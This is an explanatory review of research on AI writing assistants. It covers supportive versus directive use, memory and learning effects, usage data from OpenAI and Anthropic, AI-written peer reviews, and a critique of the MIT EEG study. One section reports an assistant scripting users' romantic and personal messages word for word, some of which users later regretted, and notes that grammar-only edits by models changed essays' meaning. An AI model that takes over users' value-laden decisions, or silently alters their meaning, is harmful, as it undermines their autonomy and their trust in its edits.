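# AI Writing Assistants and Their Effects on Authorship and Learning

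## What is the difference between helping a writer and writing for one?

An AI writing assistant is a program that uses a large language model to correct, comment on or produce text. The model learns from an enormous body of writing which words tend to follow which others, and it produces text by repeatedly adding a likely next word or part of a word. Developers train it further to follow instructions, so the same program can list the spelling mistakes in a paragraph, criticise its argument or replace it with a new one. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini do all of this. *From Crafting Text to Crafting Thought* (Liu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) reviews the research on how people use AI writing assistants and lists brainstorming, drafting, refining and getting feedback. Many tools now have a "canvas" mode, in which the model edits the document itself beside the chat window.

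Writers have long had help from dictionaries, teachers and editors, and from ghostwriters if they could pay. Switching from one kind of help to another used to take some effort, but a student who asks an AI assistant to check a comma can get a finished essay with one more request. Researchers now want to know how often people go from asking for corrections to asking for whole texts, and how this affects their thinking, sense of authorship and learning.

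### One essay, five roles

Suppose a student has to write a page on whether true loyalty requires unconditional support. An assistant could play any of five roles.

As a corrector, an AI assistant changes "a loyal friend dont always agree" to "doesn't always agree". As a commentator, it points out that the draft's second paragraph treats criticising a friend as abandoning them, and asks whether the student believes that. As a suggester of sentences, it offers "tell the truth, even when it hurts" in grey letters after the student types "A loyal friend sometimes has to", and the student accepts with one key. As a rewriter, it smooths a rough paragraph but can change its meaning, for example by turning "I stuck up for my brother and I shouldn't have" into "Unconditional support can enable harmful behaviour", a different and less personal claim. As a drafter, it takes only the question and returns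 an essay, including its thesis.

| Role of the AI | Who plans | Who words | Who revises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrector | Student | Student | Student, while the AI fixes slips |
| Commentator | Student, sometimes prompted by the AI | Student | Student, choosing which comments to act on |
| Suggester of sentences | Student, though each accepted sentence steers the next | Both | Mostly the student |
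| Rewriter | Student | AI, working from the student's draft | AI |
| Drafter | AI | AI | Student, if anyone |

In *supportive use*, the person decides what the text says and writes most of it, while the AI explains, comments or corrects. In *directive use*, the AI decides the content, structure or wording, and the person mainly approves it. *Delegation* is the extreme case, where the AI writes text that the person submits or sends. The top two rows of the table are usually supportive and the bottom two usually directive. Sentence suggestions can be either, depending on how many the student accepts.

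The assistant's role alone does not determine whether it is helping a student or writing for them, though. An assistant that only comments can still decide an essay's content without writing any of it, for example by telling the student to argue that loyalty is owed to principles and to use Antigone as the example. A student can also ask for a full draft, read it as an example, close it and write something else.

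Human tutors worked through the same problem decades ago. According to Liu and colleagues, American university writing centres began around the 1940s as "labs" or "clinics" that cleaned up students' papers before submission. About forty years later, they turned towards developing the writer. One result was minimalist tutoring, in which the tutor withholds corrections and gets the student to find and solve the problem. Liu and colleagues count even a suggested wording as directive guidance. This is a stricter use of "directive" than the one above, under which an essay with a single borrowed phrase is still the student's own.

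*Drift* is a movement over time from supportive to directive use, and people use the idea in three senses. A person drifts when, for example, a student who asked for comments in September asks for whole paragraphs in March. A product drifts when, for example, developers add a button to a grammar checker that writes the next section. Liu and colleagues describe this kind of change, with tools evolving from fixing surface errors to creating language with writers. A population drifts when directive use makes up a growing share of its members' AI use.

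A shift toward asking for drafts among users as a group is weak evidence that individual users have changed. If 100 people ask only for comments, and 100 newcomers who ask only for drafts join them a year later, the share of users asking for drafts rises from zero to half even though nobody has changed their habits. To show that individuals change, a researcher has to follow the same people over time.

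### Why people regard writing as thinking

Much of the worry about directive use rests on the belief that writers work out what they think by writing. If writing only recorded finished thoughts, it would matter little who did it. Thomson (2026), in *The process of writing*, traces the belief partly to a 1981 paper by Linda Flower and John Hayes, and finds their account still apt. Flower and Hayes asked people to think aloud as they wrote. They distinguished three processes: planning (setting goals, finding ideas and ordering them), translating (turning the plan into sentences) and reviewing (reading and changing what is there). Any of these can interrupt any other.

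The loyalty essay shows why the interruptions matter. The student plans to argue that loyalty means standing by someone whatever they do. While writing that sentence, the student notices that it makes a bank robber's getaway driver a model of loyalty, and has to change the plan. The student found the objection because they had to put the idea into words. If an assistant writes the sentence, the student may still notice the problem while reading, but has to catch it in a fluent, finished sentence they didn't write.

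Hayes later revised the model in *Modeling and Remodeling Writing*, adding working memory, motivation and transcription (getting words onto the page). He also removed planning and reviewing as separate processes, along with the "monitor" that had switched between them. The model's components are therefore open to dispute, and a case against AI drafting should not rely too heavily on them.

A second account distinguishes two ways of writing. Bereiter, Burtis and Scardamalia (1988), in *Cognitive Operations in Constructing Main Points in Written Composition*, call the simpler one *knowledge telling*. The writer takes one cue from the topic ("loyalty") and another from the type of text ("give an opinion, then reasons"), searches memory with them, writes down whatever seems to fit, and uses that as the next cue. In *knowledge transforming*, the writer works out both what is true or believable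 and what will work on the page for a reader, and solving one kind of problem keeps raising problems of the other kind. A writer who wants a stronger argument might look for an example, find that it doesn't fit, and change the belief.

To test this, the three researchers had 36 children from grades 4, 6 and 8 and six adults plan an essay aloud on whether children should choose their school subjects. Raters gave the lowest grade to a main point that was a plain yes or no, a middle grade to a qualified answer (yes in high school, no in grade school), and the highest to a point that went beyond the question, such as that children should get more choice as they get older. They also looked in the transcripts for six problem-solving moves, including searching for a main point and checking whether the ideas held together. Older writers took longer and made more sophisticated points, and the moves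 could statistically account for the difference. This fits the theory but doesn't prove it, because the study had only 42 people, and they differed in age and schooling as well as in method.

Knowledge telling can produce a sensible, well-formed text because memory and the conventions of the genre supply the order, so a tidy essay was poor evidence of hard thinking long before chatbots. In a second experiment, Bereiter and colleagues asked children to choose between good and bad paraphrases of a main point they had written themselves. The younger children's answers suggested that they had never meant to make a main point. Siddiqui, Feliciano and colleagues (2025) argue in *AI in the Writing Process* that chat assistants reinforce knowledge telling by encouraging writers to accept text passively. That seems right for the drafter, but the commentator's question about criticism and abandonment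 could have the opposite effect, because it gives the student the kind of problem that knowledge transforming depends on.

### What producing the words does for memory

Experimental evidence also suggests that people remember what they produce better than what they read. In *The Generation Effect*, Slamecka and Graf (1978) gave 24 students 100 cards each. Half read complete word pairs such as "rapid–fast". The other half saw "rapid–f" and a rule, here "synonym", and had to come up with "fast" themselves. Everyone said both words aloud, and the clues were specific enough that the second group nearly always came up with the same words the first group read. Afterwards, the students who had produced the second words recognised more of them and were more confident about them.

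A later experiment in the series, which used rhymes, tested whether the extra effort had simply made people more attentive. Memory improved for the words people produced but not for the clue words printed on the same cards, so general attentiveness did not explain the effect. If essays worked this way, students would better remember the sentences they had composed but get no extra benefit for the ones they had accepted. That is a guess, however, and a list of word pairs is very different from an essay.

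Researchers measure the size of such an effect by dividing the difference between two groups' averages by the *standard deviation* (SD), the usual spread of scores within a group. This lets them compare results from tests with different scales. If a test has an average of 70 and an SD of 10, about two thirds of students score between 60 and 80, and a teaching method that raises the average to 73 has an effect of 0.3 SD. Papers often write this number as *d* or *g*.

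Bertsch and colleagues (2007) pooled 86 studies in *The generation effect* and found that producing material had an average advantage of 0.40 SD over reading it. A later review by McCurdy, Viechtbauer and colleagues, *Theories of the generation effect and the impact of generation constraint*, covered 310 experiments. Both reviews found the largest advantage on tests given more than a day later, when a teacher would want students to benefit.

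The evidence is less consistent for connected texts. Schindler and Richter (2023), in *Text Generation Benefits Learning*, found an average advantage of 0.41 SD, which extra time on the task did not explain, but several of the individual experiments had found no benefit. Participants in these experiments "generated" text through modest tasks, such as filling in missing letters or putting scrambled sentences in order, and did not have to think of a thesis.

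Classroom studies of *writing-to-learn*, in which pupils write about a subject to understand it, are closer to essay writing. *The Effects of Writing on Learning in Science, Social Studies, and Mathematics* (Graham, Kiuhara and MacKay, 2020) combined 56 experiments in grades 1 to 12 and found an average gain of 0.30 SD. *Learning through writing* (Clearing House Unterricht, 2023), a review of that work, gives a total of 6,235 students and a plausible range of 0.20 to 0.41 SD. It reports that the average gain means about 61 per cent of the students who wrote did better than the average student in the comparison group. The writing ranged from brief notes to full arguments, and the researchers could not show that any one type, subject or age group gained more than another.

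In one experiment, 73 tenth-graders wrote a textbook-style explanation of a topic in biotechnology for younger pupils. Two of the four classes then reworked the material as a newspaper article, while the other two copied from the board or filled in worksheets. The classes that wrote twice scored 0.70 SD higher on the next test and 1.09 SD higher eight weeks later. With only two classes in each group, a good teacher or a lively class could account for part of the gap. *The Writing Effect*, by Wexler, describes the general effect across the field as small and the results as mixed.

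On average, writing about a subject helps pupils learn it modestly, with an effect size of 0.30. The pooled studies date from 1998 to 2017 and mostly compare writing with no writing. A student who edits an AI draft does something in between, and these experiments don't show how much of the benefit that student would get.

### Handing work to a tool

Psychologists use the term *cognitive offloading* for shifting mental work outside the head. Examples in Risko and Gilbert's *Cognitive Offloading* (2016) include tilting one's head to look at a rotated picture and setting a reminder on a phone. *Metacognitive training facilitates optimal cognitive offloading* reports from earlier work that reminders can cut memory errors in laboratory tasks by a factor of ten or more.

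The harm from relying on a tool shows up later. In *Consequences of cognitive offloading*, Grinschgl, Papenmeier and Meyerhoff (2021) had 172 students copy arrangements of twelve pictures from one window of a tablet into another, with only one window visible at a time. Students could offload the task of remembering by looking back at the original constantly, or they could memorise several pictures per look. For half the students, the original took two seconds to open. They looked back less and did worse at the copying, but remembered the arrangements more accurately in a surprise test at the end. In a second experiment, offloading still hurt memory when students knew that the test was coming.

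In the third experiment, however, students who had to offload as much as possible but knew about the test almost completely made up the loss. Grinschgl and colleagues conclude that it matters a great deal whether a person is trying to learn while using the tool. Remembering where pictures were is different from working out an argument, but the result does count against the idea that offloading always does the same amount of harm.

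In *Artificial intelligence, cognitive offloading and implications for education*, Lodge and Loble (2026) try to turn this into advice for Australian schools. University of Technology Sydney's *Experts warn unstructured AI use in schools risks cognitive atrophy* (2026) summarises their report as saying that teachers should help students offload lower-order tasks to AI while students learn to regulate their own work. Lodge and Loble call this "beneficial offloading" in Education International's *AI and cognitive offloading*. The AI takes over effort that has little to do with the lesson, so students have more left for the lesson itself.

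Yan, Greiff and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing performance gains from learning when using generative AI*, accept that AI can free working memory but add that this does not by itself produce deeper engagement. A student freed from worrying about spelling may give more attention to the story, or may just finish sooner. What counts as lower-order also depends on the learner, since a seven-year-old may be writing specifically to practise the spelling that would distract a law student. Some researchers suspect that using AI does longer-lasting harm to people's own thinking, which they call *cognitive debt*, but this remains a hypothesis.

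### Performance, learning and authorship

*Performance* is how good someone's work is while they have help, and *learning* is what they still know or can do later without it. Yan and colleagues give the example of a student who crams all night and may do well on a test the next morning but be unable to use any of the material a month later. They argue that research on AI in education often blurs the two. One review of 69 studies was meant to measure how ChatGPT and similar tools affect student learning, but it reported a gain of 0.7 SD in "academic performance". Yan and colleagues think this probably reflects success on the immediate task. In another study, AI help improved the feedback that undergraduates gave one another, but the improvement shrank once the AI was gone.

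The natural way to tell learning from performance is an *unaided test*, which people take without AI after a period in which some of them had it. Not every writer needs to pass one. Someone writing to a landlord just needs a clear letter, so only performance matters. For a student, the essay is mostly a means of learning, and few people will need the essay itself.

"Who is the author?" can also mean several things. It can mean who contributed the ideas and the words, or who is responsible for the text if it is false or cruel. A provenance record, which marks the words that came from the person and those that came from the AI, shows much about who contributed the wording but less about who contributed the ideas. The person responsible for a text is often not the one who wrote it. A minister answers for a speech that an aide wrote, and a student who submits an AI draft answers for its errors.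 Siddiqui and colleagues touch on responsibility when they ask students whether they would be comfortable publishing their essay "in my name", though being comfortable with a text is not quite the same as taking responsibility for it.

Researchers call the feeling of authorship psychological ownership. It is the sense that a text is one's own, whoever produced the words, and it can mislead. In one of Slamecka and Graf's experiments, students produced some words and read others, then tried to tell them apart. They correctly identified the source of 74 per cent of the words they recognised, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing, even though they were tested moments after the task, on single words, with no machine finishing their sentences.

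### Telling the effect of AI from the effect of who uses it

Many studies compare people who use AI with people who do not, and the comparison can be very misleading. Suppose that 100 strong writers average 80 on an essay test, 100 weaker writers average 60, and AI has no effect on anyone's score. If 80 of the weaker writers and 20 of the strong ones choose to use AI, the users will average 64 and the non-users 76. It would be correct to report that AI users scored 12 points lower, but the whole gap comes from *self-selection*, because the students who chose to use AI were weaker writers on average to begin with.

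*Random assignment* removes the problem by letting chance decide who uses the AI. If a coin toss sends each of the 200 students to a group with AI or a group without it, each group will have roughly 50 strong and 50 weaker writers and start from an average near 70. If the AI group then scores 75 and the other 70, the AI is the most likely reason. With fewer students, chance is more likely to leave one group stronger, so researchers often check that the groups are similar. Siddiqui and colleagues randomly assigned 90 undergraduates to three ways of writing, 30 to each, and the groups' average ratings of their own confidence were 3.9, 4.03 and 4.06.

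Bereiter and colleagues warned in 1988 that expert writers are sure to differ from other people in various ways that researchers find hard to measure or control. Students who ask a chatbot for comments also differ in such ways from students who ask it to write the essay.

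## How much do assistants already write, and is their share growing?

Chatterji, Cunningham, Deming and colleagues (2025), economists at OpenAI and Harvard, sorted ChatGPT messages by purpose. According to National Review, writing made up 40 per cent of work-related messages in June 2025. About two-thirds of all writing messages asked ChatGPT to edit, critique, translate or otherwise work on text the user supplied, and the rest asked for new text.

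The United Nations University goes too far in calling ChatGPT "more editor than author". The text a user supplies may be someone else's, such as an article to summarise. Requests to change text also include complete rewrites, in which the AI words every sentence. The two-thirds of requests counted as changing text cover three of the five roles in the previous section: the corrector, the commentator and the rewriter. The figure also doesn't measure change over time, so it can't show whether requests for new text are becoming more common.

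### The directive share on Claude

Anthropic, which makes Claude, has measured several times how people use it, so the results can be compared over time. For each edition of its Economic Index, it samples conversations and has Claude sort them into five patterns. Two count as *automation*. In a "directive" conversation, the user hands over a task and Claude completes it with little back-and-forth. In a "feedback loop", the user automates the task but gives feedback as needed. The other three count as *augmentation*, in which the user asks for explanations, works through a task with Claude in rounds, or asks for feedback on their own work.

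In *Economic primitives*, the January 2026 edition, Anthropic (2026) reports how the shares moved on Claude.ai, its chat product.

| Month | Directive | All automation | All augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 27% | 41% | 56% |
| August 2025 | 39% | 49% | 47% |
| November 2025 | 32% | 45% | 52% |

More than half of the jump to 39 per cent had reversed three months later. Anthropic still sees an underlying trend towards automation, but thinks the August figure made it look faster than it was. Three readings are weak evidence for a trend, and the next one went the other way. In *Learning curves*, which covers February 2026, Anthropic (2026) found that augmentation had risen slightly again because a few more people were asking for explanations or for feedback on their work.

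Some of the change may not reflect how willing people are to delegate. Between August and November, Anthropic changed the model that sorts the conversations, though it had earlier found that such changes have modest effects. The mix of users also varies with the time of year. Coursework fell from 19 to 12 per cent of conversations between November and February, partly because students in some countries were on winter break. Programmers have also been moving their work from chat to more automated products, which may make the remaining chats look more collaborative.

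Anthropic also defines "directive" differently from the previous section. A student who asks Claude to fix the commas in an essay is having a directive conversation by Anthropic's definition, even though the student wrote the essay. A student who has Claude draft the essay and then spends ten rounds asking for livelier paragraphs is augmenting. The shares also cover every kind of task, and coding accounts for about a third of conversations. They therefore can't be compared with the ChatGPT figures and are only indirect evidence about writing.

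Businesses that connect their own software to Claude delegate far more. In November 2025, 64 per cent of this traffic was directive. The traffic included requests to write personalised sales emails and draft replies to business correspondence. However, Anthropic sees each request as a single prompt and response, sometimes from the middle of a longer session, so the traffic may look more directive than it is.

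The June 2026 edition classifies what each conversation produces. Anthropic (2026) found that about a third of conversations ended in a written product such as a document or presentation. Among coursework conversations, 21 per cent produced documents or reports, 20 per cent explanations and 6 per cent academic papers. These figures also cannot show whether the shares are growing, because Anthropic had not classified outputs before.

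Counting the documents an assistant produces doesn't show who decided what they say. In Anthropic's report, Claude's answers usually require about a year more schooling to understand than the user's prompts. The gap nearly disappears for blog posts, academic papers and emails, and Anthropic suggests that people may be pasting in drafts or source material written in a similar style. If so, many of these texts started from material the user supplied.

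### What writers do when they can choose

Students tend to under-report drafting with AI, so records of their conversations with it are better evidence than their own accounts. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay of about 500 words. One group could use any AI tool and had ChatGPT open in a browser tab, and about 70 per cent of them used AI.

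Of the students with access, 56 per cent asked for explanations, 29 per cent for drafts, 23 per cent for edits and 16 per cent for summaries of readings, with some asking for more than one. Contractor and Reyes used the logs to class 61 per cent of the AI users as working with the AI, 9 per cent as having it do the work and 27 per cent as doing both, so more than a third delegated at least some of the task. These students had supervisors in the room and knew that a test would follow, which probably gave them more reason to try to learn than a student at home with a deadline has.

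Adults with no test ahead of them split about evenly between heavy and light use of a chatbot. For *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) recruited people online to write about whether money leads to happiness and let 55 of them use a chatbot however they liked. Twenty-seven used it extensively to generate text. The other 28 had it write less than 40 per cent of the essay, and 12 people refused to have it generate the essay at all. Someone who took a third of an essay from the chatbot would therefore still count as a light user. Both experiments used versions of GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and writers may let the stronger models of 2026 write more.

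### AI-written reviews at a scientific conference

The clearest upward trend in AI-written text is in peer review, where researchers assess one another's papers before publication. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine-learning conference, publishes its reviews, so outsiders can run them all through a detector, a program trained on examples of human and AI text to tell the two apart by their wording.

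Emi (2025), in *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated*, applied a detector made by his company, Pangram, to the reviews for the 2026 conference. The detector sorts texts into five classes: fully human, lightly, moderately or heavily AI-edited, and fully AI-generated. It classified 15,899 reviews, or 21 per cent of about 75,000, as fully AI-generated, and found some AI involvement in more than half. ICLR (2026) later reported a final total of 76,139 reviews by 18,054 people. The conference allowed reviewers to use AI for spelling and grammar, but using AI to write a whole review could break the conference's code of ethics.

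Pangram sells the detector, so its error rate needs checking. Emi ran the detector on ICLR's 2022 reviews, which predate ChatGPT. It classed none as fully AI-generated and about 1 in 10,000 as heavily AI-edited. Even if it wrongly classed 1 in 10,000 human reviews as fully AI-generated, that would be only about eight in 76,139, so such errors cannot explain a count of nearly 16,000.

The 2022 test doesn't rule out another kind of error, though, because it doesn't show how a review would be classified if the reviewer read the paper, wrote rough notes and had a chatbot turn them into prose. Such a review would express the reviewer's judgement in the AI's wording. Abdulhai and colleagues describe the same 21 per cent as "generated or heavily edited", a looser claim than Emi's.

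Emi argues that many reviewers also let AI judge the papers. Reviews with more AI involvement gave higher scores, and he reasons that the scores should have been the same if reviewers had used AI only to phrase their own opinions. But reviewers chose whether to use AI, and lenient ones may have been more likely to. *ICLR, LLM-Generated Reviews, and What the Data Shows*, a researcher's blog post, adds that earlier analyses had found AI-generated reviews to be harsher. It also says that the detector seems to have missed some clearly AI-generated reviews, in which case the 21 per cent figure is too low.

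A detector can therefore estimate how much of a large collection has AI wording, if someone has measured its false alarm rate on similar text. But it cannot show who formed the opinion, and a score alone is poor grounds for punishing anyone. Consistent with this, ICLR requires reviewers to disclose AI use and holds them responsible for the output. According to the blog post, it uses detectors only to flag cases for people to examine.

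*Detecting AI-Generated Content in Academic Peer Reviews* (2026) applied one detector to several years of reviews and found virtually no AI-generated reviews at ICLR in 2022 and 2023, a rise in 2024 and a much steeper one in 2025. At a journal the study calls NC, the detector flagged 1 of 287 reviews (0.35 per cent) in 2023, 8 of 460 in 2024 and 50 of 406 (12.3 per cent) in 2025.

Figures from different detectors aren't directly comparable. *MELD* (2026) found that 38.6 per cent of ICLR review summaries in 2025 scored above a threshold based on older reviews. The summary is only one field of the review form, and *MELD* cautions that its score is not a calibrated probability that AI wrote the text. Scores also shifted when ICLR changed the form between 2021 and 2022, before ChatGPT existed. Changes to the form can therefore explain part of a difference between years, which is also a reason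 for some caution about Emi's 2022 comparison.

AI-written reviews have become more common, but reviewers' gradually increasing reliance on AI may not explain the whole rise. Some reviewers may have started by asking for grammar checks and later asked for whole reviews, while others may have switched directly from writing reviews entirely themselves to having AI write them.

### Personal messages sent as written

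Private messages leave no public archive to scan. The best evidence on them comes from *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study led by Anthropic researchers. It used Claude to rate 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025 for signs that the AI might distort people's beliefs, value judgements or actions. The last category, which matters most for writing, covers users who hand over actions that ought to express their own values, such as deciding what to say to a partner. Most often, the AI gave these users a complete script.

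In one group of conversations, users asked for romantic messages over 50 to more than 100 exchanges. Claude supplied the exact words, the emojis and instructions such as to wait three or four hours before sending. Users sent the messages with little or no change and came back for the next one.

Severe cases of this kind were rare, at between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 conversations. In 0.018 per cent of conversations, or about 270 of the 1.5 million, Sharma and colleagues also found signs, such as later regret, that people had actually acted against their values. One group of roughly 50 cases involved people who had sent AI-drafted or AI-coached messages to partners, relatives or former partners and then wrote things like "it wasn't me".

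The true number of regretted messages is probably higher, because the method misses anyone who doesn't return to the same conversation to complain. The 0.018 per cent figure also doesn't measure how often people send AI-written messages, since someone who is happy with an AI-drafted apology leaves no sign of regret. The ratings are approximate too. Claude's were within one level of a human's more than 95 per cent of the time, but the scale has only four levels. About 8 per cent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for one of the three distortions, compared with under 1 per cent in software development.

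To look for a trend, Sharma and colleagues examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential for distortion rose over the year, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10 per cent. It also rose within the riskiest topics, so a change in topics cannot fully explain the increase.

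However, people who rate conversations are unusual, and their reasons for rating may have changed. If 5 of every 100 rated conversations are troubling and 50 are complaints about simple mistakes, a better model that removes those complaints raises the troubling share from 5 to 10 per cent, even though the number of troubling conversations stays the same. Sharma and colleagues raise this possibility and do not attribute the rise to any one cause.

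### Do individual writers drift?

None of these figures come from tracking the same people from month to month. The closest large study is *Learning curves*, in which Anthropic compared people who had signed up at least six months earlier with newer users. The longer-term users were much less likely to have directive conversations and more likely to iterate. Anthropic had guessed that experienced users would automate more, and it says this result is evidence against that.

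The result is also evidence against individual drift, but it is weak because the two groups are different people, and early adopters were often technical users with demanding tasks. Anthropic also cannot see the people who signed up a year ago and have since left, and they may have delegated the most.

Within a single conversation, people usually don't delegate more and more. Sharma and colleagues found that when users delegated personal decisions and messages, their reliance most often stayed steady, and they returned for help at each new step. A substantial number of conversations did escalate. In the small MIT experiment described in the next section, people wrote several essays over a few months, and some participants were mostly copying and pasting by the third session. It is plausible that individuals delegate more over time, but the evidence so far is poor.

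### What the products invite

Writing tools can now produce more of a text than they used to. Gmail began offering to finish users' sentences in 2018, and in 2023 Google added a "Help me write" button that drafts a whole email from a short instruction. Apple's Writing Tools, released in 2024, list "Proofread" and "Rewrite" side by side, so users can have a text rewritten as easily as corrected.

Such features make directive use easier. An unrequested suggestion appears before the writer has finished the thought, and accepting it takes less effort than composing an alternative. A drafting button removes the need for a plan. A whole-text rewrite takes one click to accept, but checking it means comparing two versions line by line. Checking can matter even for small requests, because Abdulhai and colleagues found that models asked only to correct grammar still changed the meaning of essays.

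The best evidence that the product itself affects how much people delegate comes from Anthropic's June 2026 report. Anthropic compared its chat products with Claude Code, a programming tool in which Claude works through long tasks by itself. People also use Claude Code to write blog posts, and their requests resemble those in chat. The typical chat conversation that produced a blog post or article had 13 rounds, whereas the typical Claude Code session had a single human prompt.

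Across all kinds of output, Claude Code users left more decisions to the AI even when both groups used Sonnet, one of Anthropic's mid-range models, so a better model doesn't explain the difference in delegation. But users chose their product, and people who want to delegate may prefer Claude Code.

Delegation can fall even when assistants gain more powerful features. Directive use fell between August and November 2025, while Anthropic added file creation and a memory that lasts across conversations. Anthropic suggests the new features may have encouraged collaboration, but it did not test this.

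The reasons companies build these features are mostly conjecture. One theory is that users reward them. Sharma and colleagues found some support for this, since conversations in which users handed over personal decisions and actions got more thumbs-up ratings than average. But ratings were well below average when users had acted on the AI's words and regretted it. Companies that train models to win immediate approval could therefore encourage delegation that some users later regret.

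Sharma and colleagues also tested whether training passes this preference on. They used a preference model, which scores possible answers during training according to what people tend to like, to pick the best of up to 32 answers to each of 360 artificial prompts. The prompts were designed to get Claude to take over people's decisions and judgements. Picking the top-scoring answers made little difference to how often Claude did so, which means this preference model neither strongly encouraged delegation nor discouraged it.

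A commercial motive is also plausible, because a tool that produces a finished email in seconds is easy to sell. But thumbs-up ratings only reflect what people liked about a single conversation, not what a company intended or whether its customers stayed.

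## Do people think less while they write with AI?

A student who pastes a chatbot's paragraph into an essay may have read it closely and kept it because it was right, or may not have read it at all, and the finished essay looks the same either way. *Cognitive engagement* is the mental effort and attention a person puts into a task. Researchers can't observe it directly, so they infer it from brain recordings, what people remember afterwards, logs of clicks and keystrokes, or people's own reports.

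The best-known study of engagement during AI-assisted writing is the MIT Media Lab's *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Kosmyna, Hauptmann et al., 2025). The researchers recorded the brain activity of 54 people writing essays and interviewed them after each essay. They released the paper as a preprint in June 2025, before peer review. What the participants could remember of their own essays is stronger evidence than the brain recordings, which attracted most of the attention.

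### How the experiment worked

The participants were 18 to 39 years old and came from a few universities in the Boston area. Kosmyna and colleagues randomly assigned them to three groups of 18. One group wrote with ChatGPT, then running GPT-4o. Another could search the web but not use a chatbot, and the third had no tools. In each session, participants chose one of three essay questions from the SAT, an American college admission test, and had 20 minutes to answer it. One question asked whether true loyalty requires unconditional support.

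Each participant stayed in the same group for three sessions. Eighteen returned for a fourth, in which the nine who had used ChatGPT wrote without it and the nine who had written unaided used it. The search group had no fourth session. The experiment took four months.

Participants wore an electroencephalography (EEG) headset while they wrote. EEG measures the faint voltages that reach the scalp when many brain cells are active together. It tracks changes within thousandths of a second but is poor at locating them. The website for *Your Brain on ChatGPT* lists this as a limitation of the study and gives the example of the hippocampus, a deep structure important for memory. Analysts usually divide the signal into frequency bands, from delta waves (under about four cycles a second) through theta and alpha to beta waves (roughly 13 to 30 cycles a second).

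Kosmyna and colleagues measured connectivity with the dynamic direct transfer function (dDTF) and did not report how strong these waves were. The method fits a model that predicts the signal at each electrode from the recent signals at all the electrodes. If the recent signal at electrode A improves the prediction for electrode B, and the improvement doesn't come only through a third electrode, the method records a link from A to B. It measures the link from B to A separately, so a headset with 32 electrodes has 32 × 31 = 992 possible links in each frequency band.

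Such a link is a statistical relationship between two signals. It suggests that activity in one area may influence activity in another, but it doesn't show what the writer is thinking about or how good the thinking is.

### What the brain recordings can support

Kosmyna and colleagues reported that brain connectivity "systematically scaled down with the amount of external support": it was strongest and most widespread in people who wrote unaided, weaker in the search group and weakest in the ChatGPT group.

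In a commentary on the preprint, Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026), psychologists and epidemiologists in Vienna and Dresden, praise the project's ambition but dispute much of this, partly because the pattern has exceptions. In some frequency bands, the ChatGPT group had stronger connectivity than the search group. In the beta band, it also had more significant connections than the unaided group, a measure Kosmyna and colleagues used to compare the groups elsewhere.

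Stanković and colleagues explain that a "significant connection" is a link that was significantly stronger in one group than in another. Because this measure is relative, a group with fewer significant connections did not necessarily have weak brain activity overall.

The number of comparisons also matters. Researchers commonly call a difference significant if chance alone would produce one at least that large less than 5 per cent of the time. With 992 links to test, chance would produce about 50 "significant" differences in a single band even if ChatGPT had no effect on anyone's brain. Researchers usually correct for this by applying a stricter threshold as the number of tests grows. Kosmyna and colleagues say that they applied a correction "when multiple comparisons were involved", but Stanković and colleagues could not tell whether it covered all of the tests. The first stage alone involved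 up to 1,000 tests. In the preprint, Kosmyna and colleagues also don't report the results of those tests or explain how they chose them.

The preprint's sample was also small. Stanković and colleagues calculate that a design like this needs about 159 people to have a 95 per cent chance of detecting a medium-sized effect. The more usual target of 80 per cent would require about 100 by the same calculation, and the study's 54 participants give it roughly an even chance. Small samples miss real effects, and the effects they do find tend to look larger than they are. Some of the preprint's comparisons of essays on a single topic use only two to four essays per group.

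Even a reliable difference in connectivity would be hard to interpret. Brain activity would probably differ between someone composing a sentence and someone reading one on a screen, even if both were concentrating equally hard. Kosmyna and colleagues did not separate the recordings into stages such as finding ideas and writing them down, so they can't compare brain activity during the same stage. Stanković and colleagues add that lower connectivity could reflect shifts of attention, a change of strategy or lower motivation.

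The preprint interprets low connectivity in two ways. Links weakened in the ChatGPT and search groups by the third session, and the preprint's summary attributes this to a familiar set-up and to "neural efficiency", meaning that the brain needs less activity to do the same job. The ChatGPT group also had weaker links than the unaided group, which the preprint interprets as a sign of lower engagement. Either interpretation could be right in either case, and the EEG data alone can't show which is. A second critique, *Débito cognitivo ou déficit metodológico?* (Evangelista, 2026), also argues that the study's problems are conceptual as well as technical.

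The recordings are therefore consistent with people engaging less when ChatGPT writes for them, but they add little evidence that this happens.

### The 47 per cent figure

Many articles and social media posts claimed that ChatGPT reduced brain connectivity by 47 per cent. The Blaze reported that connections "dropped from 79 to just 42" and quoted the technology writer Alex Vacca calling this "a 47% reduction in brain connectivity". The percentage is not in the preprint's abstract or its summary of results. It is the difference between the unaided group's 79 significant connections in the alpha band and the ChatGPT group's 42, divided by 79.

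Although 42 is 47 per cent less than 79, the difference doesn't measure a loss of connectivity. According to Stanković and colleagues, 79 links were significantly stronger in the unaided group and 42 were significantly stronger in the ChatGPT group. Nothing dropped from 79 to 42, because the numbers describe different groups of people. If one class did clearly better than another on 79 questions of a long exam and clearly worse on 42, it wouldn't follow that the second class knew 47 per cent less.

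### What the writers could remember

The study's strongest result came from a memory test rather than the headset recordings. After the first session, the researchers asked participants to quote a sentence from the essay they had finished minutes earlier. In the ChatGPT group, 15 of 18 had difficulty, compared with 2 of 18 in each of the other groups, and none of the ChatGPT users quoted correctly. Small samples are a problem mainly for subtle effects, and this effect is large. If the tool made no difference, a gap as wide as 15 to 2 would occur by chance only about three times in 100,000.

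It is less clear what the gap means. *The Cognitive Debt of Digging Through Preprints*, an early critique in a newsletter, points out that people would be expected to have trouble quoting words they mostly didn't produce. The experiments on the generation effect, in which people remembered words better if they had come up with them, predict the same thing. The search group's results support this explanation, since its members had plenty of outside help but had to write their own sentences, and they could quote them as well as people with no tools could.

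Stanković and colleagues see the search group's result as evidence against the preprint's broader claim that people lose more as they delegate more to a tool. They also doubt that reciting one sentence is a good test of learning, since a writer may remember an argument well but its wording badly. ChatGPT's sentences may have been more complex and so harder to memorise. Kosmyna and colleagues asked participants about the arguments in their essays, which would have been a better test, but did not report the answers.

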